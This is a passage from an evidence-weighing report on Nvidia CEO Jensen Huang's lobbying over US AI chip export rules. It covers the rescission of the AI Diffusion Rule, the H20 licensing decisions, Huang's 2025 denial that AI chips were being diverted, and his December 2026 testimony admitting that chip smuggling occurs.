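Huang's appeal in Washington on 30 April, two weeks before the rescission was announced, was milder than his later remarks in Taipei. He assumed the administration was already rewriting the rule and didn't ask Trump to abolish it. King and Hordern reported in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* (2025) that he said the new rule, "whatever it turns out to be", had to recognise how much the world had changed. He also warned that China was "right behind us" and named Huawei as a formidable rival.

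Nvidia also uses registered lobbyists, and federal law requires quarterly reports of what it spends on lobbying, which issues it raises and which agencies or chambers of Congress it contacts. These reports can show how much effort a company puts into lobbying, but they are much weaker evidence of success because they don't name the officials contacted or record what anyone said to them. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist, so the reports need not include a phone call between Huang and the president.

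### Who else wanted the rule gone

The Verge, a technology news site, interpreted the reversal as a result of flattery. The order of events fits that interpretation, since Huang praised Trump, promised American factories and asked for a change before Trump rescinded the rule. But the order would be the same if Trump had already intended to scrap it.

Many other companies and governments also pressed for looser chip controls. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, attacked the rule in January before BIS published it. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to drop the numerical caps on middle-tier countries but keep the security requirements for data centres. The European Commission objected to the rule, which split EU member states between tiers. Saudi Arabia lobbied for easier access to chips.

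The administration also had its own reasons to rescind the rule, and they explain the date of the announcement better than anything Huang did. Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May, and Trump spent that week in the Gulf. If he had left it in place, his officials would have begun enforcing limits on his hosts' chip purchases while he was announcing investment deals with them.

One way to look for Nvidia's influence is to compare its arguments with the government's. Huang's distinctive claim was that limits on American sales would help a rival's platform grow. When the Commerce Department announced the rescission, it instead cited lost innovation, paperwork and the insult to countries put in the second tier. Any technology company might have made the first two complaints, and the third seems more diplomatic than commercial. The comparison doesn't settle whether Nvidia influenced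 the decision, because officials don't have to publish the argument that persuaded them.

The announced rescission also went further than Smith or Huang had publicly requested. Smith wanted to keep part of the rule, and Huang expected a replacement. The administration therefore probably had motives besides pleasing them.

### The H20 comparison

The H20 is a useful comparison because it involved the same company, the same president and nearly the same weeks. Huang also cared more about it than about the AI Diffusion Rule, which he told Thompson was only about a tenth of the matter.

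In early April 2025 Huang went to a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Within a week the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia's $500 billion announcement came days later and did not change the decision, which suggests that flattery and pledges were not enough to win a policy.

In July the US government promised to license the H20 after all. Huang had met Trump a few days earlier, so his second attempt to persuade Trump in person may have worked. But the United States was also negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly linked the chips to those talks. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

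Huang lost in April, when Trump wanted to put pressure on China, and won in May and July, when the administration had something to gain by agreeing with him. Three decisions are too few to rule out a larger role for Huang, who may well have shown Trump what the administration could gain.

The GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, recalled criticising Huang for lobbying to kill the bill. She later told the Senate that he had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the 2025 defence bill. Congress did remove them, but the White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have been the only reason.

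John Kennedy, a Republican on the same committee, skipped a meeting with Huang and said Huang was not "an objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*.

### Huang's contacts with Trump and Lutnick

In December 2026, Huang testified under oath about his dealings with the administration. He had resigned on 12 November over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang returned to his job 11 days after resigning, following an intervention by Trump. Members of two House committees questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

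Huang told the House that Trump and Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026). He said that before the Megaspeed affair became public in October 2026, he spoke to Trump a handful of times over the course of a year, usually by phone, and met Lutnick about as often. He rarely exchanged texts with Trump and never emailed him. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said.

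That sounds more distant than his remark six months earlier that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", which Boak quoted in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a few calls a year might include some late at night.

A few calls are enough to change a policy, so what Huang and Trump discussed matters more than how many calls they had, but it will be hard to establish. Mollman reported that other Nvidia employees usually attended Huang's meetings with Trump and Lutnick but not his phone calls with the president, which he generally left the room to take alone. Huang also said he removed messages "on a routine basis". When asked whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick, he said he didn't recall.

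Nvidia's payments raise the same problem of timing. At the Senate hearing, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether the company had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Huang said, "I believe we did." He acknowledged dining at Mar-a-Lago but twice denied paying the reported $1 million to attend. He said Trump invited him after hearing he was in Florida to collect an award. The exchange is in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026), by the newsletter Decoding Fox News.

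The largest known payment, $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, came after the announced rescission, so it cannot have bought that decision. House Democrats were more interested in a later decision, and Gregory Meeks pressed Huang on why the administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China a month after the donation. Huang said the donation and the approval were unrelated, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He told the committees that the White House had asked for the money. He didn't know who made the request, but said it wasn't Trump and, to his knowledge, wasn't Lutnick.

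Huang also acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials. He denied that they or the former Megaspeed executive had asked him to oppose tighter export controls or to lobby Trump for chip sales.

Trump's role in Huang's return is better documented than his reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Trump telephoned Huang twice during the 11 days and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. The White House openly took credit. By November 2026, Trump was willing to use his political influence to help Huang, but this doesn't show that he already felt that way in May 2025, a month after cutting off the H20.

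### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

The main purpose of the AI Diffusion Rule was to stop the diversion of AI chips, so Huang's case against it was stronger if little diversion was occurring. On 17 May 2025, four days after the Trump administration announced the rescission, he told Bloomberg, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

He gave two reasons, Droulers reported. The first was the size of the systems. Nvidia was now selling its latest chips in racks of up to 72, and a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons, too heavy to put "in your pocket or your backpack". The second was that buyers knew diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying from Nvidia, "so they monitor themselves very carefully".

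Heavy systems can still be smuggled, because a front company can order one, take delivery in a permitted country and ship it on as ordinary freight. Nvidia had also sold many older and smaller servers that were easier to move. Wanting to keep buying from Nvidia deters a buyer from smuggling only if Nvidia is likely to find out, and a company set up to buy chips for someone in China may not care about getting a second order.

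Critics of the Gulf deals warned that same week that the chips could reach China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained that nobody had explained how Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would prevent this.

In March 2026 Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Lutnick that Huang's statements had been "contradicted by reporting available at the time" and might have misled officials. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites three pieces of reporting, and they are not equally good evidence:

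- **The Singapore investigation.** The authorities there were already looking into possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips. This is the most damaging to Huang, since police were investigating the very thing he said there was no evidence of.
- **Malaysia's imports.** The value of AI chips entering Malaysia had risen by more than 3,000 per cent in a year. That could mean smuggling, but Malaysia was also building many data centres.
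- **Engineers with hard drives.** The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers were carrying data into Malaysia, but only in June 2025, so its story could not have contradicted Huang in May. The engineers were also going to the chips, which suggests remote use rather than diversion, and BIS had not yet closed that gap.

Huang could reasonably have said in May 2025 that no one had proved large-scale smuggling. "No evidence" was wrong.

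Later evidence cast more doubt on Huang's claim. The senators cited a *Financial Times* estimate that at least $1 billion of advanced AI processors reached China in the three months after Trump tightened controls in spring 2025, the same period in which Huang made the claim. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send China about $510 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that the scheme used shell companies and false buyers. According to the senators, some of the servers contained B200s, which belong to the Blackwell generation whose bulk Huang had cited to allay concerns about smuggling.

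Quartz (2026) listed other federal cases, including an alleged $160 million in exports of H100 and H200 chips and a scheme that sent processors through Malaysia and Thailand. Indictments are only accusations, but several together are meaningful evidence of smuggling.

In *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, lawmakers turned the argument about the hardware's size against Nvidia, reasoning that if the hardware is so hard to hide, the company ought to explain what it knew about such large quantities going missing. Nvidia answered the Banks-Warren letter by calling strict compliance "a top priority" and the diversion of its computers "a losing proposition", as Tom's Hardware reported in *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*.

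### What Huang conceded in December 2026

Huang changed his position over two days of testimony. On 1 December he told the House that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Members asked several times whether he stood by his 2025 claim, and he pointed instead to Nvidia's compliance procedures, according to the Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). A leading House Republican told reporters that Huang had "recanted", as Curi reported in *Willful blindness* (2026), but by the committee's account he had declined to defend or withdraw the old statement.

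Huang was more direct in the Senate on 3 December. When the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips, Huang replied, "Regretfully. I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that there are "sources of leakages" along the way.

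| Subject | Huang on 17 May 2025 | Huang in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether diversion happens | "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | He believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips in them |
| How easily hardware can disappear | Too large to smuggle easily | A long supply chain with "too many points of leakages" |
| Who checks the buyers | Buyers "monitor themselves very carefully" | Knowing the end users "is a real problem for the world, for us" |

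In 2025 Huang relied on customers to monitor themselves. In 2026, when Andy Kim of New Jersey asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that the people using it were "not my customers" and that Nvidia struggled to know who they were. He also told the House that advanced chips needed strong licensing rules, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

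He conceded nothing about Nvidia's own conduct. In his opening statement to the Senate, he said he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That doesn't rule out sales to customers who diverted chips without Nvidia believing it. The statement is also narrower than the legal test. Banks and Warren pointed out that US export rules treat a company as knowing about a violation if it was aware of a high probability of one, and that an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding bad news.

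No one has shown that Nvidia failed that test. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complies with export control laws.

Huang said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres and compared the chips there with the number it had sold. He told Van Hollen that these checks turned up "no evidence that the claims were substantiated", according to the Decoding Fox News transcript. But when Van Hollen asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang said Nvidia was learning of them from the press and did not yet know them all. Nvidia's checks at the data centres it knew about therefore provide little evidence about chips held by companies it didn't know existed.

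Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025. Huang testified that he learned of this only afterwards and didn't know the reason, NPR reported. The reason may have had nothing to do with smuggling. Still, in October 2026 Huang publicly vouched for a customer that his staff had stopped supplying the year before. He told the House that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. Teter testified the next day, and a committee summary found that the two appeared to contradict each other on several matters, according to Wang's *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (2026).

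Huang offered the senators a technical remedy, Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia designed to verify the identity and location of its chips after they leave its immediate customers. He acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse it. Smugglers would have good reason to refuse it unless Washington made the system a condition of sale.

Van Hollen cited a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Even at a high estimate of $50,000 per chip, including servers, that is about 92,000 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's default allocation for an entire middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100s over three years. To import 92,000 chips into one country, Megaspeed would probably have needed approved status, which required a security review. But the rule would have come too late for much of this hardware, because Megaspeed's rapid growth began in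 2023.

Most of the evidence of smuggling also concerns Southeast Asia, where many buyers needed no licence once BIS stopped enforcing the rule. Huang's false assurance therefore mattered more for Singapore and Malaysia than for Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia still needed a licence.
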